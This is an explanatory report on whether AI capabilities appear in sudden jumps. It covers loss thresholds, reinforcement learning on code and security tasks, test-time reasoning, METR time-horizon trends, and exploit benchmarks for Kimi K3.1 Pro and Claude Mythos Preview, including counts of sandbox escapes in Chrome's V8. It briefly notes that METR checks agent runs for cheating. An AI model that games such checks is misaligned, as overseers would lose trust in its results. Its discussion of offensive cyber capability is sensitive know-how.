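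If models improve gradually at the steps of a task, measuring that progress could give some warning before they can do the whole task. However, Windows on Theory notes that people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before anyone has solved it.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Du and colleagues offered a way to keep the idea of emergence without tying it to size. They defined an ability as emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If performance is scaled so that random guessing counts as 0, their rule is:

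performance = 0 when L ≥ η

performance = f(L) when L < η

L is the pre-training loss, η is the threshold for the task, and f(L) increases as the loss falls. A developer can bring the loss below the threshold with a larger model or more training data. This would help explain why Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, trained on more and better-filtered text, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute.

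To test the role of size, Du and colleagues added 28 smaller models, each trained on between 33 and 500 billion tokens, to their three large ones. Models with the same loss scored about the same on all 12 benchmarks, whatever their size. When the researchers plotted the three large models' scores against training compute instead of loss, the curves for different sizes mostly did not match.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found much the same on an artificial task in which models had to recognize and continue a sequence they had seen earlier. Larger models learned this from fewer examples, but all sizes learned it at about the same loss, except the smallest model on one version of the task.

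Equal loss reliably indicates similar ability only when models are trained on the same data. Du and colleagues warned that losses aren't comparable between models with different data or different ways of splitting text into tokens, so the loss of 2.2 at which their models began to improve on exams and math problems is not a general threshold. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the data largely determine how training loss translates into loss on other tests.

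The clearest counterexample is in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025). Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe continued training Llama 2 7B, a mostly English model, on text in Basque and other languages. They trained one version on only the new language and another on the new language plus some English. The two became equally good at predicting Basque text, but according to Berti and colleagues, only the version trained with English suddenly gained eight percentage points on Basque multiple-choice tests. The other had largely lost the ability to work out a new task from examples in the prompt.

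This case also shows that a score can lag behind a real change. The version without English became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones almost immediately, but the problem showed up in its accuracy only around 3,000 training steps in, when the difference was large enough to change which option it ranked first.

### What each side has conceded

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the "mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that some reported emergent abilities seemed to be mirages, but that they were not claiming language models cannot have such abilities. They accepted that other abilities might really appear abruptly, and that the best metric arguably depends on what people want from a model.

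Wei and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, had already acknowledged in 2022 that scoring could explain part of the effect. In the 2023 reply, Wei also accepted that some of the reported cases might be noise, and that a curve might turn out to be smooth if someone trained enough models of intermediate sizes. Wei still maintained that flat results from small models don't show where improvement will begin. Du and colleagues, who think the thresholds are real, say larger models are not guaranteed to cross new ones.

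Researchers still disagree about how many jumps reflect a real change in skill. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps, and that researchers can't yet reliably tell which ones come from a change in the model's internal workings.

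## The view that training methods matter more than size

Researchers first debated jumps by comparing models that differed mainly in size. Many recent gains have come from training a model further without making it larger, or from letting it compute for longer before it answers. Bengio and colleagues conclude that these two sources have contributed a growing share of the improvement since January 2025. A sudden gain in an ability may therefore mean only that a developer started training for it.

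### How reinforcement learning improves programming

Pre-training teaches a model to write code that resembles code people have written. Reinforcement learning adds a check on whether the code works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic loop:

1. The training software picks a programming problem that comes with a set of tests.
2. The model, acting as an agent, reads files, writes a program and tries it out.
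3. A computer runs the tests in an isolated environment. The reward is the number of tests passed divided by the total.
4. The training software adjusts the parameters to make high-reward attempts more probable.
5. The loop repeats thousands of times with new problems.

For the fourth step, many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the software compares each with the others:

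advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four attempts at a problem pass 10, 6, 2 and 2 of ten tests. The average reward is 0.5, and the advantages are about 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the first attempt and lowers it for those in the last two. Nobody has to grade the attempts, and the number of parameters stays the same. But if all four attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

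Tests are a convenient reward because the same code always gets the same score. But they cover only some inputs, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), from UC Berkeley and Amazon, instead used a program verifier, which tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The reward was the weighted share of the required proofs that succeeded.

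The researchers used Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The success rate on DafnyBench, a benchmark of provably correct programs, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. When the agent also had to fix reported problems in real software projects, the share it resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Partial credit worked better than a pass-or-fail reward under otherwise identical training, probably because fewer groups of attempts had identical scores.

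### Why security tasks suit the method

Finding security flaws is hard, but models can be trained to do it partly because a claimed flaw is often easy to check. If a model produces an input that is supposed to crash a program, a computer can run the program on that input and see whether it crashes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives another reason. OSS-Fuzz, a project that automatically tests open-source software, has collected tens of thousands of confirmed flaws, far more examples than other security tasks offer.

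A complex program can crash in dozens of ways, so the check should reward only attempts that trigger the intended flaw. Language models gave different judgments of the same answer, so Xiaomi used a fixed rule instead.

The same kind of training can improve defense. After a model repairs a flaw, a computer can check that the harmful input no longer works and that the program still passes its ordinary tests. Hacking also uses many of the same skills as everyday debugging, so a developer could make a model better at hacking without intending to.

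### More computing at the time of use

A model can also do better on a task without any change to its parameters. A transformer does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, about 2 FLOP per parameter, whether the token is easy or hard. This is a problem for long sums, because a model that answers directly must take all the digits into account before it writes the first one. For example, 44,444,444 + 55,555,555 is 99,999,999, but changing the last digit of the second number to 6 makes the answer 100,000,000.

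If the model writes out the sum column by column, each step only requires adding two digits and a carry, and the model can read the earlier carries in its own text. This explains why step-by-step prompting produced the sudden improvement in addition that the *International AI Safety Report* describes. It also helps explain how a model with only 40 million parameters could add eight-digit numbers, as reported in the 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities.

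Having a model write out its working moves part of the computation from training to use. A model with 10 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens before answering uses about 2 × 10^13 FLOP, the same as a model with 1 trillion parameters that answers in ten tokens.

Reinforcement learning adds to the benefit by making models more likely to write useful reasoning steps. Longer reasoning doesn't always help, since reasoning models sometimes produce irrelevant or repetitive steps. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, and Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how far the gains extend to other fields.

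### Smaller models that match larger ones

If methods matter more than size, newer models should be able to match older ones that were larger or took more computation to train. GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5, outperforms it on a range of benchmarks, including the PhD-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. A 2024 study that Bengio and colleagues cite estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year.

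That estimate is about compute, but we can use it to roughly estimate size. If developers keep the number of training tokens per parameter fixed, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. A model could then match one from a year earlier with 1.4 to 2.4 times fewer parameters, and one from three years earlier with about 3 to 15 times fewer. Companies now train on many more tokens per parameter, which allows even smaller models.

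Leading American companies rarely publish parameter counts, so direct comparisons are scarce and price sometimes has to serve as a proxy for size. Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a model trained for security work, handles 90% of routine vulnerability scanning and leaves the rest to OpenAI's more expensive GPT-5.4, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI.

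Some of this catching up depends on large models. In distillation, a model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, and researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it can spread an advanced ability quickly but can't by itself improve the best models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The best public evidence about training content comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as K3 with substantially more post-training compute, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, up from 44 for K3 (Schock, 2026, *Aufholjagd: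 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

K3 had been weak at hacking despite its size. In July, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tested it on ExploitBench for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench measures how far a model gets toward a working exploit for each of 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome. TechInformed reported that K3 scored 32% and never reached the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest models in the comparison reached that stage for 20 flaws on average. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. It suggested that K3's training material, possibly including other models' outputs, might explain why its hacking lagged behind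 its general ability.

Moonshot uses a different test, in which an agent must exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%.

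Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the skill increased steadily as Moonshot scaled up post-training. The company traced it to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security content in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

Training content clearly mattered, because removing the security material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model, which was trained without that material, kept 83% of the other version's gain over K3 (47.7 of 57.2 percentage points). Size can't explain either result, since all three models have the same base. Practice at ordinary programming most likely carried over to writing exploits.

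However, the filter may have missed some security material, and K3's original pre-training data probably contained plenty of it. The 83% is therefore the share of the gain that remained when Moonshot filtered this material out of the later training stages. A model that had never seen any security material might do much worse.

The score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose only from 56% to 61%, but small gains in reliability multiply over the many steps of an exploit. The public saw the exploit success rate more than double in three months. The change was less sudden for Moonshot, which could watch the rate climb during training.

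### What larger models add

These results don't show that size is unimportant. K3.1 Pro's post-training started from a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and nobody has shown that the same training would do as much for a model a tenth as large. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that K3's developers chose that size because open-weight models had stayed at around 1 trillion parameters while reinforcement learning improved. They expected the gains from better methods to reach a limit if the base model stayed the same size.

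One reason to start with a larger base model is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. Suppose a working exploit earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average will produce a success to learn from on only 1.6% of problems, compared with 56% for a model that succeeds once in 20. Two base models that both look nearly useless at a task could therefore differ greatly in ability after identical post-training. Giving partial credit narrows this difference but doesn't remove it.

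Experiments on mathematics support the case for size. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learned more from the same compute and the same number of examples, although the benefit of extra size shrank as models grew. But the training method also affects the highest score a model can reach. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that different reinforcement learning methods leveled off at different scores, and that technical choices within a method could raise or lower its limit.

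The two sides also sometimes mean different things by scale. Reinforcement learning can use a great deal of compute without adding any parameters. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, it used only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, but OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Gains from reinforcement learning are evidence against parameter count as a measure of ability, but much weaker evidence against compute. People disagree in the same way about why Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is skilled at hacking, with some attributing it to the model's size and others to training on security tasks.

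### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A developer could settle much of this by training base models of different sizes on the same data and giving each the same kinds of post-training. Moonshot has published results for only one size:

| Post-training | Smaller base model | K3 base model (2.8 trillion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original K3 post-training | Not published | 33.3% |
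| Extended, without security material | Not published | 81.0% |
| Extended, with security material | Not published | 90.5% |

The missing scores should rise almost as steeply as Moonshot's if the method matters most, and stay low in all three rows if the skill depends on a large base. If both matter, the smaller model should improve, but by less. The developer would need to give every model the same amount of computing at the time of use and repeat the runs, because models of the same size can differ by chance.

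Another design holds total compute roughly constant. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning and varies how much compute goes to a larger model, more attempts, more learning from each attempt, or better feedback. The total includes the compute spent on scoring the attempts. Otherwise, a method whose feedback takes a lot of compute could look more efficient than it is.

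Companies have several likely reasons not to publish such comparisons for their largest models. Building a second base model just for comparison would cost a great deal, and the results would show competitors which methods work. To compare hacking ability, a company would also have to train the more dangerous version, and publishing the comparison would show potential attackers how it became dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed. Even Moonshot, whose comparison Maier calls rare, did not disclose its training data or how much compute it used, so outsiders can't tell how much of K3.1 Pro's gain came from more training and how much from better training.

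## Has the ability to write and debug software grown in steps?

The first big improvement in programming also came from training data. In 2021, OpenAI trained models of GPT-3's design on a large collection of public code and named them Codex. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the company tested them on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. Each problem describes what a function should do, and a solution counts only if it passes all the problem's tests. With one attempt at each problem, GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, solved none, while the largest Codex model, which has 12 billion, solved 28.8%.

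### From GPT-3 to Codex

OpenAI trained Codex in many sizes. The table gives six of the eight that *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists.

| Codex parameters | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 85 million | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| 679 million | 16.2% | 41.0% |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
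| 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

Across all eight model sizes, each doubling in size added between about 1 and 3.3 percentage points to the one-attempt HumanEval score, with no sudden jump at any size. HumanEval gives no credit for a nearly correct program, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't always produce a sudden jump. The problems differ in difficulty, and the size at which models begin to solve them varies from problem to problem.

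The ability to write software jumped between GPT-3 and Codex. Even the smallest Codex model solved more problems than GPT-3, which is almost 15,000 times its size. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open-weight model trained partly on code, solved 11.4% of the problems. When OpenAI started Codex from GPT-3's trained parameters instead of random ones, training was faster but the final scores were no better, possibly because the training data contained so much code.

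Earlier results on Google's exercises for beginners showed a different pattern, with the share of correct programs rising 2.6-fold as the model doubled in size from 68 to 137 billion parameters. The Codex results don't show which pattern is typical, because the largest Codex model has far fewer than 68 billion parameters.

Models with specialized training kept their advantage for some time. By 2023, a version of Meta's Code Llama with 7 billion parameters and extra Python training solved 38.4% of HumanEval problems, compared with 23.7% for the general-purpose LLaMA with 65 billion. A 34-billion-parameter model derived from Code Llama reached 69.5%. The survey found that papers reported inconsistent HumanEval scores for the same models, so small differences mean little.

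### Learning to repair code

Codex wrote a program but did not then look for errors in it. Programmers spend much of their time finding out why a program doesn't work, and in 2023 two groups studied whether models could do this too.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, ran each program a model wrote, gave the model the result and asked it to try again. In some versions the model also explained its code line by line. Accuracy rose by up to 12 percentage points on tasks that came with tests, but by only 2 to 3 points on database queries, where the model had no tests to run.

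Those gains don't account for the tokens spent on repair. A model could use the tokens it spends fixing one program to write several new ones instead. The first version of *Demystifying GPT Self-Repair for Code Generation* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on difficult programming problems, giving each the same number of tokens. Repair helped GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5. Both models were limited by their ability to work out what had gone wrong. GPT-3.5 repaired more programs when GPT-4 explained the errors, and GPT-4 repaired more when human programmers did. A later version of the study added other models and found that the gains were often modest and sometimes absent.

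This looks like a jump between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the two models differ in size, data and training, so comparing them can't show what caused it. GPT-3.5 could repair some of the easier programs in the Google-led study, so the threshold depended on how hard the problems were and whether repair had to work better than starting again.

Since then, developers have made repairing code part of training. An agent rewarded for passing tests can learn to read error messages because they help it pass. In 2023, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems reported in real Python projects. The best model fixed just under 2% of them, without being able to run any code. By 2026, the Berkeley and Amazon researchers' Qwen agents, with at most 35 billion parameters, fixed 72.5% on a similar test. Tools, training and easier selections of problems all contributed to the difference.

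### Why debugging changes the arithmetic

The earlier calculation of p^20, the chance of getting 20 steps right in a row, treated every mistake as final. Suppose a model gets a step right with probability p, and notices and fixes a wrong step with probability d. The chance that the step ends up right is then

p + (1 − p)d

With p fixed at 90%, a better debugger completes much longer tasks:

| Share of errors fixed (d) | Chance that a step ends up right | Chance that all 20 steps end up right | Number of steps completed half the time |
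|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 50% | 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 90% | 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 95% | 99.5% | 90% | 138 |

The last column is roughly 0.69 / [(1 − p)(1 − d)], so it doubles whenever the share of errors the model misses halves. Raising the repair rate from 0% to 50% doubles the task length, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%. If a model's debugging improved by the same number of percentage points each year, the length of the tasks it could complete would therefore grow at an accelerating rate, with no sudden change in skill.

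Checking can also do harm. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, points out that models sometimes spoil correct answers when someone asks them to reconsider, and recommends that evaluators record both repaired errors and spoiled answers. If the model breaks a correct step with probability s, the formula becomes

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)d

If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and debugging fixes 50% of the wrong steps but breaks 5% of the right ones, a 20-step task succeeds 14% of the time. That is only slightly better than the 12% without debugging. Good tests help the model find wrong steps and make it less likely to change right ones.

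The formula also assumes that one uncorrected mistake doesn't make the next more likely. In the same paper's experiments, models without written reasoning made more errors per step after earlier errors. With its reasoning mode on, Alibaba's Qwen3 kept a fairly stable accuracy up to the hundredth turn. Reasoning may thus help models complete longer tasks in two ways, by catching errors and by keeping the remaining ones from causing more.

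### How METR measures the time horizon

HumanEval and its successors filled up quickly, and a percentage on one benchmark can't be compared with a percentage on another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in 2025 to put weak and strong models on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score.
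2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an estimate.
3. It runs an agent six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the length of the task.
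5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in the fourth step can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated 50% and 80% horizons of about 55 and 20 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Those two points imply that b is about 1.4, so the curve predicts 96% success on five-minute tasks and 12% on four-hour tasks.

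A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a competent newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A two-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon as METR first measured it. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same tendency across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of runs on a single task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if repeated runs were independent. An agent's result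 therefore depends heavily on which task it gets, and much less on luck during the task than the formula for independent steps implies.

Researchers have begun to look for the error rates that produce METR's curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared that curve with one in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a task takes humans, as it would if the risk of failure were constant throughout the task. On a large set of mathematical programming puzzles, the two curves ranked the models almost identically. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) lists several reasons why it is hard to tell from METR's data how risk changes during a task, including correlated runs and errors in the human times.

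### The trend since 2019

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and supplies the first five rows of the table below.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
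|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

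METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026, so its current figures for the older models may differ slightly.

The doubling time on the new tasks depends on the starting date. It was 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

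Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. If that doubled every seven months, as in the original trend, it would reach about 17 hours a year later. At the recent models' faster rate, doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 54 hours, which is longer than a work week of about 40 hours.

Forecasters who knew the data well underestimated this growth. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, half her central forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative but warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

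Models don't always rank in the same order on software skill as on general ability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164 on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that uses only software engineering benchmarks. On the full index, GPT-6 Astra leads by 166 to 164.

### How far to trust the numbers

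The measurements are weakest for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The other 26 times are estimates. METR says the set can't give reliable results above 16 hours, and the shortage of long tasks is why the 2026 models have wide intervals. The November update has longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates.

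The measured times are biased in both directions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that counting only people who succeed makes tasks look shorter, because those who would have needed longest tend to give up. METR thinks its times are probably too long overall because the people it pays don't know the project.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much this matters. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that lengthens all task times by the same factor raises the trend line without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had hired stronger people for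 the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check that.

The choice of tasks affects the slope more. When METR changed its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because the estimates for GPT-4 dropped and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI model by the same amount. They instead used a statistical model from educational testing, in which success depends on the gap between a student's ability and a question's difficulty, and let the data determine how difficulty rises with time. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do most 30-minute tasks, but going from 30 minutes to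 five hours takes a much larger one, even though both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

Their version predicted success on unfamiliar groups of tasks better than METR's, and it moved some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes outside METR's confidence intervals. Measurement can also create an apparent jump here, because a steadily improving model would seem to leap forward as it crossed the flat stretch.

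But the flat stretch can't explain the recent pace, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed it in February 2025 and the horizon grew about twelvefold in the following year. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted their measure of ability directly, without converting it to human time, the curve was almost identical to METR's after rescaling. They do warn that tasks longer than those in the current set could bring another flat stretch or a steep one.

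### Work that a computer can't check

METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work, which has no test for success written in advance. The November update therefore included tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff decided whether they would use them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. With so few such tasks, it's hard to say how fast models are improving.

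Results are similar for ordinary office work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two newest, which lead its general index.

The most detailed data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reported in November 2026 on how well agents handle the tasks that the company's researchers give them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Performance varied a great deal with the kind of work, even within programming. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

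In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used these data and similar figures from Google to estimate the longest real tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's chart suggests.

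That gap depends partly on the 80% requirement. Critics have replied to Naam that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of requests can't be done by anyone, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which may be possible only on very short tasks. OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps a few hours, far more than the 16 minutes at 80% but far less than a week. The large difference between the two horizons also suggests that a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty in real research, where an agent may fail at a ten-minute job and finish a three-hour one.

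### Steps, a steady exponential or an acceleration

On tasks that a computer can check, progress since 2019 is best described as exponential growth that sped up around 2024. A single doubling time of seven months fits the later models badly, and the faster pace has lasted through several generations of models from different companies. The change roughly coincides with the first reasoning models, which fits the view that training methods matter more than size.

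It is less clear that the growth is still accelerating. In January 2026, the estimated doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days. The November estimate was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Progress probably didn't slow down, because the two estimates use different tasks, and the old task set gave 109 days for the same period as the 89-day estimate. But the estimates don't show doubling times getting steadily shorter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also from November, does point to faster progress at one company. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

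METR's chart is poorly suited to detecting single jumps. Opus 4.6 seemed to be one because its time horizon was more than twice that of Opus 4.5, which came out only two and a half months earlier. But a doubling time of 131 days would have predicted a horizon of about eight hours, which is within the interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. Comparisons between models are more reliable than these intervals suggest, because all models are tested on mostly the same tasks. Even so, a new model's horizon would have to be several times above the trend for the chart to show a jump with confidence.

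A jump and a faster trend can also occur together. In a November post in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data on Anthropic's models and found that the data fit a substantial jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. This is one forum user's reading of a graph with few points, and METR argues in its own assessment that a jump is not the whole explanation.

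The clearest steps are on narrower tests. Codex could solve problems that GPT-3 could not, GPT-4 gained from repairing its code where GPT-3.5 did not, and Kimi's exploit score more than doubled in three months. The Codex and Kimi gains came from different training, not from a larger model. Because METR averages over 228 tasks, sudden gains on a few of them would barely change its curve.

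## Claude Mythos Preview: a test case of a sudden jump

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organizations. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was two months old and could rarely turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. METR estimates the new model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but that estimate covers many kinds of software work and has a wide margin of error. Tests of security skill alone, especially those that give partial credit, are more informative about this jump.

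A cyberattack takes two skills, finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance at developing exploits, but that its advantage at finding vulnerabilities was harder to establish.

### Developing exploits

Anthropic's first evidence came from the Firefox browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in one part of Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These counts overstate the range of flaws Mythos Preview could exploit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a standard version of the test, with 250 attempts per model, in which nearly all of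 Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws. It could exploit four flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. The test also left out some of the browser's defenses.

University researchers published two harder tests in May. The first, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), gave nine models 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, together with the patch for each flaw. The researchers left V8's standard defenses on, including a sandbox that confines a web page's code to its own area of memory. Each model had three runs per flaw and up to 300 turns per run. Software checked for 16 achievements, which the researchers grouped into five stages. For six of the models, the table shows the number of flaws on which the model reached each stage in at least one run.

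| Model | Ran the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Full code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

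Lee and Brumley also did a second set of runs, in which the software prompted models to continue if they stopped early. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that across both sets, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws and no other model achieved it on any. GPT-5.5 achieved it once in the original study, but only with OpenAI's own agent software. For one flaw, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had once discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complicated.

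Mythos Preview also cost the most, at about $204 per run, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5 and $30 for Opus 4.7. More runs of the cheaper models might have produced a few successes. But Lee and Brumley found that these models often got stuck well before they ran out of turns, so longer runs alone would probably not have let them match Mythos Preview.

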